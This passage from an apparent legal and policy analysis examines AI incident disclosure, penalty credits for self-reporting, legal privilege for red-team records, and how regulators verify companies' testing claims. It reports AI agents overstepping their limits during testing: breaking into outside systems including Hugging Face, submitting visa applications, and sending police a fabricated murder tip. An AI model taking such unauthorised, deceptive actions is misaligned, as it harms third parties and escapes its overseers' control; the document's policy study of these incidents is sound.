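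Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. It said it had been trying to disclose quickly and should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. A company that reports within days will get some things wrong, and a law meant to encourage early reports has to let companies correct them without treating every correction as proof of an earlier lie.

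The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found at least one further incident. On 4 August it reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent Anthropic a list of questions on 10 August and found the answers inadequate. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't said how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their authorised limits, or whether it had told anybody. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

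His letters show one drawback of disclosure that a penalty credit doesn't address. Anthropic attracted these questions because it had published something. A developer that never searched its records, or searched them and said nothing, would have faced fewer questions in August.

### Visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic kept widening its search to include less serious cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sending sensitive forms to real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the agencies, partly because the organisations involved asked it not to, but two soon identified themselves.

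The US State Department said that Claude had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, and that it hadn't processed any because all were incomplete. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, says they were submitted between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which is probably a mistake. If that date is correct, those 19 went unreported for about fourteen months. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, is also the source for the date Anthropic contacted officials about the applications, 8 October.

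On 18 July, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the developer told those affected | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI saw its own part on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
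| Three break-ins by Claude | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May to August, on the likelier account | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the agency |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, without naming the police force |

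Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, criticized AI companies for often disclosing such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. That is accurate when measured from the event, but Anthropic was unaware of its incidents for most of that time. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to report it. It took about three months to find the April break-in and another three days to start telling the victims.

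On this evidence, slow discovery was a bigger problem than concealment among the large developers in 2026. A credit for disclosure can shorten only the nine days. To shorten the 72 days, a law would have to get developers to look at their records sooner, by paying for the search or requiring it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the companies supplied the dates of discovery, and a company that had known for longer would have a reason to hide it. Outsiders have had some chance to check, since METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed the models' behaviour in OpenAI's case, and METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's. Second, the table includes only disclosed incidents, so it would miss any break-in that a developer found and kept secret. Two companies that publish detailed reports may not be typical.

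In these incidents, the tests also caused the violations that the developers found in their test records, a problem that the drafters of testing clauses don't seem to have considered. A clause that excuses whatever a company discovers "through testing" could excuse the damage done by a badly contained test. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the credit to faults that the test reveals and excluding harm that the test itself does to outsiders. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

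### From "not optional" to a year's relief

The US government at first relied on promises. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to adopt safety policies with audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

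The task force was stricter on 9 October, when it told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. Anthropic had contacted it that day about incidents involving government systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", the task force said in its statement. PJ Media noted that the statement didn't specify a penalty for failing to disclose incidents.

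Those words probably had no basis in law. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting. Axios' *Scoop* had reported earlier that Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents, that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for public reports, and that state laws didn't cover an event like the one at Hugging Face. California, for example, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

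According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), the task force changed direction on 12 November and urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability after cyber incidents. It made the recommendation, which covers the next 12 months and possibly longer, because the old standards might discourage companies from sharing information.

News organisations disagree about who benefits. Eastland's Bloomberg article, which relies on an unnamed official, describes an incentive for AI developers to report critical incidents. Reuters, citing an official statement, describes options for encouraging providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that the advice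 concerns companies that suffer attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences.

Geller's account has the best support because it quotes the advice, which refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That description fits a bank whose security was decent until AI models learned to get past it, but hardly fits the developer whose model attacked the bank. The Reuters account also fits this reading, since infrastructure companies are among the most likely targets. Eastland's account may reflect what the official hoped the advice would achieve.

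But a developer can also be a victim. In July OpenAI's models also took over part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could have asked for relief under the November advice if a federal agency had accused it of protecting that network badly. Its claim to relief for the harm to Hugging Face would have been much weaker. A developer's lawyer who reads only Eastland's account might promise too much relief.

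The relief may encourage less disclosure than it appears to, whoever it covers. Geller describes advice against enforcement when a company suffers such an attack, not a reward for reporting one. If the agency drops the penalty whether or not the company comes forward, the company has less to fear from reporting but also loses its financial reason to report. For the chatbot company, unconditional relief would reduce both the $2 million average cost of keeping quiet and the cost of confessing to zero, so the company would probably keep quiet to avoid the embarrassment.

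The advice also applies only to federal agencies, which are free to ignore it. It can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing, and Texas had sued OpenAI under state law three weeks earlier.

### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation has used another arrangement since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the safety rules, but a pilot who has broken one can send a confidential report to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can also use this program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the details that would identify anyone, and send back a dated slip as proof of filing. They use the anonymous version to warn airlines and the FAA about hazards.

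The FAA's own rules forbid it to use these reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake in some other way, for instance from radar. In that case it can record a violation, but it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
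- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet above his assigned altitude, and reports the mistake to NASA three days later. Reporting takes him perhaps half an hour and doesn't make the FAA any more likely to catch him. If radar data leads the FAA to him anyway, he shows proof that he filed the report and keeps flying.

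The pilot therefore doesn't need the large discount that Kaplow and Shavell's offenders needed. The chatbot company wouldn't need its credit of more than 80% either if it could report in confidence to a body like NASA and have the fine waived if the state found out another way. It would then report even if staying silent would cost it only a few thousand dollars on average.

In return, the state gives up information. NASA can tell the FAA that pilots keep mishearing a certain instruction, but not which pilots. Nobody checks whether the person who reported has fixed anything, and people harmed by the mistake may never hear of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. A voluntary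 scheme run by the regulator fails if companies expect their reports to lead to fines. The paper suggests separate systems for the two purposes.

The aviation system collects near misses, which are signs of trouble before a serious accident, and an AI version could be useful for the same purpose. OpenAI's team saw this kind of event in late May. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report then, and the recipient had warned other developers, Anthropic might have started its search about eight weeks earlier. This is speculative, but Anthropic did begin searching within two days of OpenAI's public announcement, so one developer's report can prompt another to look.

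Confidentiality would be harder to maintain for AI developers than for pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If an analyst removed OpenAI's name from a report about an advanced model that had taken over an internal server, competitors could still narrow the source to a few companies. When Anthropic withheld names in October, the public soon learned two of them.

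The aviation waiver also protects individuals, such as pilots, who can report without asking their airline. An AI engineer who reports to an outside body may breach a confidentiality agreement, and has no government licence for a waiver to protect. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees. A reporting system for AI would probably need one channel for companies and another for their staff.

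High reporting rates in aviation can also be a poor guide to how much AI developers will disclose. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, but pilots aren't blamed for those collisions. Developers may be much less forthcoming about a model that escaped because somebody configured a test badly.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

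The AI industry has begun to design a confidential system of its own. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), invites comments on how organisations could learn from AI security incidents in confidence. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 member organisations, drafted it. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among those involved.

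The exchange would cover near misses as well as incidents and turn them into warnings others can use, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. The aviation system is similar in this respect. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the exchange was one of the alliance's active projects by September.

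But a private exchange can't waive a fine. NASA's slip is valuable because the FAA has agreed to honour it, and no agency has promised the same for this exchange. Members could agree to keep a report secret, but their agreement wouldn't bind a regulator. American companies that share information about cyber threats do get some protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, though Reuters reported in November that the law would expire in December.

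The exchange therefore gives developers useful warnings in return for information that could hurt them. Developers will probably share technical details readily, such as a flaw in widely used software, but be more careful about reports that show what their managers knew. To get those reports, a government could waive penalties for incidents reported to the exchange within, say, 10 days, with exclusions like the FAA's.

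### If reporting becomes compulsory

Clayton's proposal for mandatory reporting would make it harder to justify reduced penalties for companies that report. A company that makes a required report is only obeying the law, so regulators may see no reason to reward it. European data protection authorities generally take that view. The EPA allows reduced penalties when the report was compulsory, but not when the check was.

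There is a good case for a duty to disclose. The organisations that Claude broke into needed to change their passwords and see what they had lost, but they didn't know about the break-ins. Whether they found out depended on Anthropic's conscience and its assessment of the risks. A duty would also apply equally to developers that publish their findings and those that keep quiet. If every developer reported the same kinds of event in the same way, the figures would be comparable, unlike those in voluntary announcements.

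The main argument against a duty to disclose, which Polinsky and Shavell's work suggests, is that it may discourage developers from searching. Nobody required Anthropic to scan 481 million records. If each discovery had brought a compulsory report and a possible fine, its lawyers might have recommended a narrower search. A legal duty must also define what has to be reported, and companies will tend to report what fits the definition and keep near misses to themselves. Developers may also write more guarded reports, particularly if a false statement carries its own penalty.

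If a duty to report replaced the credit, the chatbot company would pay the full $10 million for reporting, against a 10% chance of a $20 million fine for silence. The extra penalty for failing to report would have to exceed $80 million to make silence more expensive on average. If the compulsory report earned a 50% credit, the extra penalty would have to exceed only $30 million, and with a 75% credit, $5 million.

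A legislature that makes reporting compulsory has more reason to keep reduced penalties for companies that report, unless it can detect most failures to report or is willing to threaten very large penalties for them. The reduction rewards a company for obeying the law, but it applies to the penalty for the original violation, and failing to report carries a separate penalty. Courts similarly give shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty.

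The duty and the voluntary channel could also cover different events. Developers would have to report whenever a model enters an outsider's system or harms somebody, first to the victim and then to the regulator. They could report near misses confidentially to a separate body, without penalty. Wei and Heim likewise discuss compulsory reporting above a threshold alongside voluntary channels.

Neither channel would do much to shorten the 72 days, but the size of the credit could depend on how quickly the developer finds an incident. If the law gave a 75% reduction for an incident found within 30 days and 50% for one found within 90, the false tip would qualify for 50%, and a developer would have a reason to check its records every month instead of waiting until it heard about an incident at a rival. The January incident shows why the credit shouldn't fall to zero after 90 days. Anthropic found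 it about seven months late, and a company with nothing to gain from reporting a break-in that old might stay silent because it thought nobody else would find it.

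## What happens to the test records in a lawsuit

A penalty credit binds only the state that offers it. If the chatbot company reports its fault and the attorney general waives the penalty, the parents of a child who used the chatbot can still sue. The red-team report that earned the credit may be their best evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### One report in three cases

Suppose the five employees finish their report on 2 March. It lists 40 conversations in which the chatbot gave sexual replies to a tester posing as a fourteen-year-old, and rates the risk "high". A manager schedules the fix for the June release. In May the chatbot has similar conversations with a real fourteen-year-old, who comes to serious harm.

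The report helps the company in the attorney general's case because it predates any letter from the state and shows that the company's own testing found the fault. The company might need little more to establish the Texas defence, which applies only to the attorney general's action.

In the parents' negligence claim, the same report hurts the company. The parents have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The company can't claim that the danger was unforeseeable after 2 March, so the dispute is about whether waiting until June was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the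 value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. A jury would probably think the $0.3 million chatbot repair cheap. If the company had pulled the feature on 3 March, the report would instead be evidence of care.

The parents may also ask for punitive damages. In California they would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. They would also have to tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. That is much harder if only a junior engineer read the report than if the chief executive read it and chose June. This gives companies a reason to keep bad findings away from senior managers, who are best able to act on them.

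The damages can easily outweigh the state's credit. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so $20 million in punitive damages could be within the limit if the child's compensation is $2.5 million. In the earlier example, a company that already knows of its violation saves $1 million on average by disclosing it for a 90% credit instead of keeping quiet. That saving disappears if disclosure raises the parents' chance of winning the $20 million by five percentage points.

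### How plaintiffs have used AI developers' tests

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. In the amendment, they changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. TIME reports that their lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Internal test records are an obvious place to look for that proof.

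The family also criticises the tests themselves. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, they say in the lawsuit that OpenAI tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, and that the model got perfect scores in several categories. OpenAI tested its successor, GPT-5, on longer conversations. The family's lawyers can therefore use the better test as evidence that the earlier one was inadequate, which may slightly discourage developers from improving their tests.

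Too little testing can hurt a developer as well. The Raine family's lawyers told TIME that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same accusation and says that Altman personally overruled his safety team. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and that they include allegations of inadequate safety testing. These are still allegations, but they weaken the advice that a company is safest if it doesn't look for problems.

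A state can also sometimes get evidence without the company's tests. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the state's expert cited internal chatbot tests, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the state also relied on investigators who had posed as children on Meta's platforms. The investigators did much the same work as the chatbot company's five employees.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the clearest example so far of a developer's own account of its testing appearing in an enforcement action. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents during testing. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" beforehand, and OpenAI had described several such signs in its August report.

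OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. The state says OpenAI then refused to give details and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that its review had been extensive and transparent, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

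Defence lawyers will notice that the attorney general publicised a number the company had volunteered, and regulators will notice how little else the company allegedly disclosed. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would be only $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the injunction the state wants and from private plaintiffs who read the complaint.

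### Running the test through lawyers

The strongest protection for test records is attorney-client privilege, which covers confential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied it to AI testing. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. He asked for the company's bias tests.

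On 29 May 2026 the magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over the test data, code or results. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the tests were for legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The district judge left the ruling in place on 24 June. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the magistrate judge's ruling a roadmap for other companies. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though.

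A lawyer's name on a document doesn't by itself protect it from disclosure. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that another federal court refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs in a copyright case against OpenAI because it was a business document. Most red-teaming records are more like that spreadsheet than like Workday's tests, because developers red-team mainly to improve their products.

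*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommends using one team for ordinary performance testing and another, under outside lawyers, for legal risks. It advises the second team to share its findings with as few people as possible. This helps protect the findings from disclosure in a lawsuit, but it makes the chatbot harder to fix because the engineers need to see the failed conversations.

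Keeping the test records privileged also conflicts with earning the credit. The company needs the records to prove to the attorney general that it found the fault, but if it shows them to the government, it usually loses the privilege against everyone else. The federal appeals court that covers California confirmed this in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even where the government had agreed to keep the documents confidential. Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary may expose the records behind it.

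The testing credits in California and Connecticut create a similar choice. Workday kept its privilege partly because it hadn't argued in court that the tests showed its software was unbiased. An employer that wants a judge to weigh its good results will have to produce them, and probably the bad ones too. Houston Harbaugh adds that rules encouraging routine bias audits make it easier for plaintiffs to argue that the tests served a business purpose. Laws that encourage testing may therefore make the tests harder to keep privileged.

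A legislature can remove some of this conflict by saying in the law that disclosure to the regulator doesn't waive the privilege. Colorado's repealed 2024 Act did this for documents the attorney general requested from developers. But this protects only records that were already privileged, and the chatbot company's five employees wrote theirs without a lawyer.

### Three weaker protections

Some courts have recognised a *self-critical analysis privilege* for an organisation's frank review of its own mistakes. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a court protected a hospital's staff meetings about a patient's death. Later courts have often rejected or narrowed it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies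 have plenty of other reasons to carry them out. A red team that tests a product before each release looks much like that committee, so a developer shouldn't count on this privilege.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that step to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The parents therefore couldn't use the June repair to prove any of these in federal court. They could still use it for other purposes, such as disputing a claim by the company that a repair was impossible.

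The rule doesn't cover the March report, which came before the injury and wasn't a repair. Even when an investigation takes place after an accident, courts have generally allowed evidence of it while excluding the changes that followed. The rule also affects only what a jury may hear, so the parents' lawyer can still demand the repair records before trial. And if the fault returns in a later model and hurts a second child, the rule doesn't cover the June repair in that child's case, because the repair came before the injury, and it shows that the company knew about the problem.

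Many of the ChatGPT cases are in California's state courts, where the protection is narrower. The state has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Plaintiffs in those claims may be able to use a developer's safety update as evidence that the earlier version was defective.

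According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without waiving privilege, exempts that information from open-records laws, and limits how federal agencies can use it. These protections would help a developer that warns the government about a way to hijack its model, but not one that reports sexual replies to children, which aren't a cyber threat. Sharing a copy with the government also doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the original from the developer.

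The Act has already lapsed twice, during the autumn 2025 shutdown and again in early 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. Its current extension runs through 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 3 December the Senate's leader took the first procedural step towards a package that might include the defence bill, but negotiators hadn't finished the text, so a lawyer advising a developer that week couldn't promise that the protection would last through the month.

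### Whether to create an audit privilege

Lawmakers could go further and protect the audit itself. Oregon did this for environmental audits in 1993, and other states followed, including Texas in 1995. The Texas law, which covers environmental and workplace safety audits but not AI, lets a company keep its audit report out of civil and administrative cases. A court can still order disclosure if the audit found a violation and the company didn't promptly start to correct it.

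The main argument for a privilege is that testers will write more honestly. An employee who worries about a lawsuit may write "some edge cases, let's discuss" instead of "this will get a child hurt". An engineer who reads the vaguer note may not realise how urgent the problem is.

But a privilege can also hide a hazard from the people exposed to it. The parents could still show that their child received sexual messages, but they might not be able to show that the company had seen 40 similar conversations two months earlier. This would mostly hurt people with the strongest claims, since the report matters most when the company knew and did nothing. A company could also move its worst findings into the protected audit and leave the harmless ones outside.

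The limited evidence from environmental law gives little support to a broad privilege. In the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, according to the EPA, which opposed privilege laws, companies that didn't audit ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons for not auditing. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that facilities in states with audit laws audited more than facilities elsewhere. Both surveys relied on what companies said about themselves, and neither could measure how candidly people wrote up their audits. Still, they suggest a privilege won't persuade many companies to start testing.

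Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can even reduce liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that thorough governance documents could help an operator show due care. That seems right for a company that acts on its findings. Records are little help to a company that has rated a problem "high" and is still three months from fixing it, but a privilege to withhold records is also hardest to justify for that company.

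### Protecting the report but not the facts

A middle course is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. Ordinary privilege already works roughly this way. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company can keep its employees' communications with its lawyers confidential, but can't hide a fact just because someone told it to a lawyer. The parents' lawyer could therefore ask a manager under oath whether the chatbot had ever given sexual replies to a tester posing as a child, and when the manager found out. Eichen and colleagues say that employees may have to answer even if they learned the facts only from a privileged report.

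It is harder to decide whether the privilege covers data. In the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley argued that it covered only communications about Workday's tests. In 2026 the court protected the data and results too, because it accepted that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking. Raw applicant data would not have had that protection, but a plaintiff who must rebuild the test from it needs money, experts and access to the old version of the software. Mobley also couldn't get the applicant data from Workday, because it belonged to Workday's customers.

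American fair-lending law offers a more deliberate compromise. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has a privilege for self-tests. Suppose a bank sends Black and white testers with identical finances to ask about a mortgage, and compares how its staff treat them. The bank can keep the results from regulators and from borrowers who sue under the Act if

- it ran the test voluntarily, specifically to check its compliance with the Act;
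- the test produced information that the bank couldn't get from its existing loan records;
- the bank has taken, or is taking, appropriate corrective action if the test shows that a violation probably occurred.

The privilege doesn't cover the loan files, the fact that the bank ran a test, or the test's method, scope and dates. The bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results to the government or the public, or relies on them in its defence.

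The chatbot company's week of testing would fit these conditions well. Its employees posed as customers to create new evidence, as the bank's testers did. Under a similar AI rule, the company would keep its privilege if it pulled the feature on 3 March but would risk losing that privilege if it waited until June. The repair condition would therefore give the company a reason to act promptly.

But Regulation B rewards finding and repairing a violation, not reporting it. A legislature that also wants reports would have to drop the rule that disclosure to the government ends the privilege. Requiring the test to be voluntary would cause the same problem as the EPA's similar condition.

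An AI law could instead divide each entry in the red team's record into facts and judgments. A plaintiff could obtain the facts: the prompt, the chatbot's reply, the test date, the version tested, the names of the people who received the report and the date of any repair. The testers' severity ratings, reasons and proposals to management would stay confidential as long as the company fixed the problem promptly. The parents could then prove what the company knew and when, and the testers could write bluntly about how serious they thought the problem was.

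The company would still be at risk under this rule, because 40 sexual replies to a supposed fourteen-year-old could alarm a jury even without a "high" rating beside them. The rule would do more to keep testers candid than to protect the company from the consequences of waiting until June. A state could write it only for claims under its own law, though. Federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so the records of a hiring test might stay confidential in a state discrimination case but be disclosed in a federal one.

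## How a regulator can check the claim

Suppose the chatbot company writes to the attorney general that it found the fault in its chatbot by red-teaming, fixed it, and is now reporting it. Everything attached to the letter comes from the company, which could avoid most of a fine if the state believes its account. The state can settle some parts of the claim with ordinary business records, but it needs access to the model to check others. Perhaps only an employee can tell the state what the company left out.

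### Seven facts to check

The claim contains at least seven facts, and a company could be telling the truth about six of them.

| What the company says | Evidence | How the evidence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The test took place | Dated conversation logs, interviews with the testers | Somebody wrote the logs afterwards |
| It took place before the state's letter | A copy or fingerprint of the report, lodged with an outsider | The company lodged several reports and produces the most useful one |
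| It covered the version on sale | A version hash in the log that matches the release record | The hash leaves out the filters and instructions around the model |
| The testers tried hard | Hours worked, variety of attempts, records of computing power used | A thousand easy questions look like hard work |
| They found what the report describes | Full conversations, graded again by somebody else | The company shows a summary, or only the mild examples |
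| The repair works | A repeat test with new prompts | The company trained the model to refuse only the old prompts |
| Nothing is missing | Usage records, random samples, employees | The missing tests ran on a system that the regulator doesn't know about |

A version hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If anybody changes the model, even slightly, the string changes. If the hash the testers noted on 2 March matches the one in the release record for the version on sale that day, they tested the right model. But a chatbot's behaviour also depends on hidden instructions and filters, which the company can change separately, so the log needs hashes for those too.

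A hash can also prove that a report existed by a certain date and hasn't been edited since. On the day the testers finish, the company could send the attorney general the hash of their report, which reveals nothing about its contents. If the company later claims the credit, it hands over the report, and the state recalculates the hash and checks that the two match. This costs almost nothing, but Texas doesn't require it. A company could cheat by sending hashes of two reports, one that finds a fault and one that doesn't, so it should have to number the hashes and hand over every matching report when it claims the credit.

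Checking the repair takes many test conversations. If the repaired chatbot still gives one sexual reply in a thousand conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A program can hold that many in an afternoon, but someone then has to trust the program that grades the replies. The company also must not see the new prompts in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests, much as regulators run their own test sites for car emissions.

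Omissions are harder to find because an investigator who samples the company's list will never pick a test that isn't on it. If the red team held 50 sessions but the report covers only 40, the server records for the testers' accounts should still show all 50. If a company refuses access to such records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

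### What the state can demand

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What officials or auditors can obtain | Top penalty that could apply to a false claim | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | In force | After a complaint, performance metrics, known limitations and other necessary documents | $12,000 for a false statement about a cure | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and reports, confidential risk summaries | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues |
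| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Private auditors; attorney general sues |
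| EU AI Act | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Documents, and access to the model for the regulator's own tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office and experts it appoints |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yearly audits; for the largest developers, assessments at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Private auditors and licensed verifiers; Commerce Department |

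Texas has the most generous credit but some of the weakest tools for checking it. The attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to supply information, once somebody complains through the state's website. Ferraro and Saber point out that a single complaint is enough, even without reasonable suspicion. Under the Texas Legislature's list, he can ask for any metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any known limitations, which surely include a red team's findings. But several other items on the list require only a "high-level description". The Act also doesn't give him the power to inspect the model, though his staff could pose as customers, as New Mexico's investigators did.

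Because this power depends on a complaint, the attorney general can't use it to check companies at random. Random checks matter because, in the chatbot example, a state that checked for sham programmes only after catching a violation needed a far larger sanction to deter them. Since the Texas defence doesn't require a report, the attorney general may first hear of the March test when the company's lawyers raise it in court, perhaps a year later. He could then demand the records and question the testers under oath. But by then the company may have deleted the version they tested, and the Act doesn't require it to keep a copy.

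The penalty for lying about a cure is also small, because a false statement adds no more to the total penalty than one more curable violation would.

### Reports that nobody has to check

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, with stricter duties for those with revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. The same maximum applies to false statements. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

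The exemption seems right, because early reports such as Anthropic's in July will contain honest mistakes. But it means the state must find out what the company knew when it made the statement, which usually requires internal records.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law's implementation, is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain power to verify the companies' claims.

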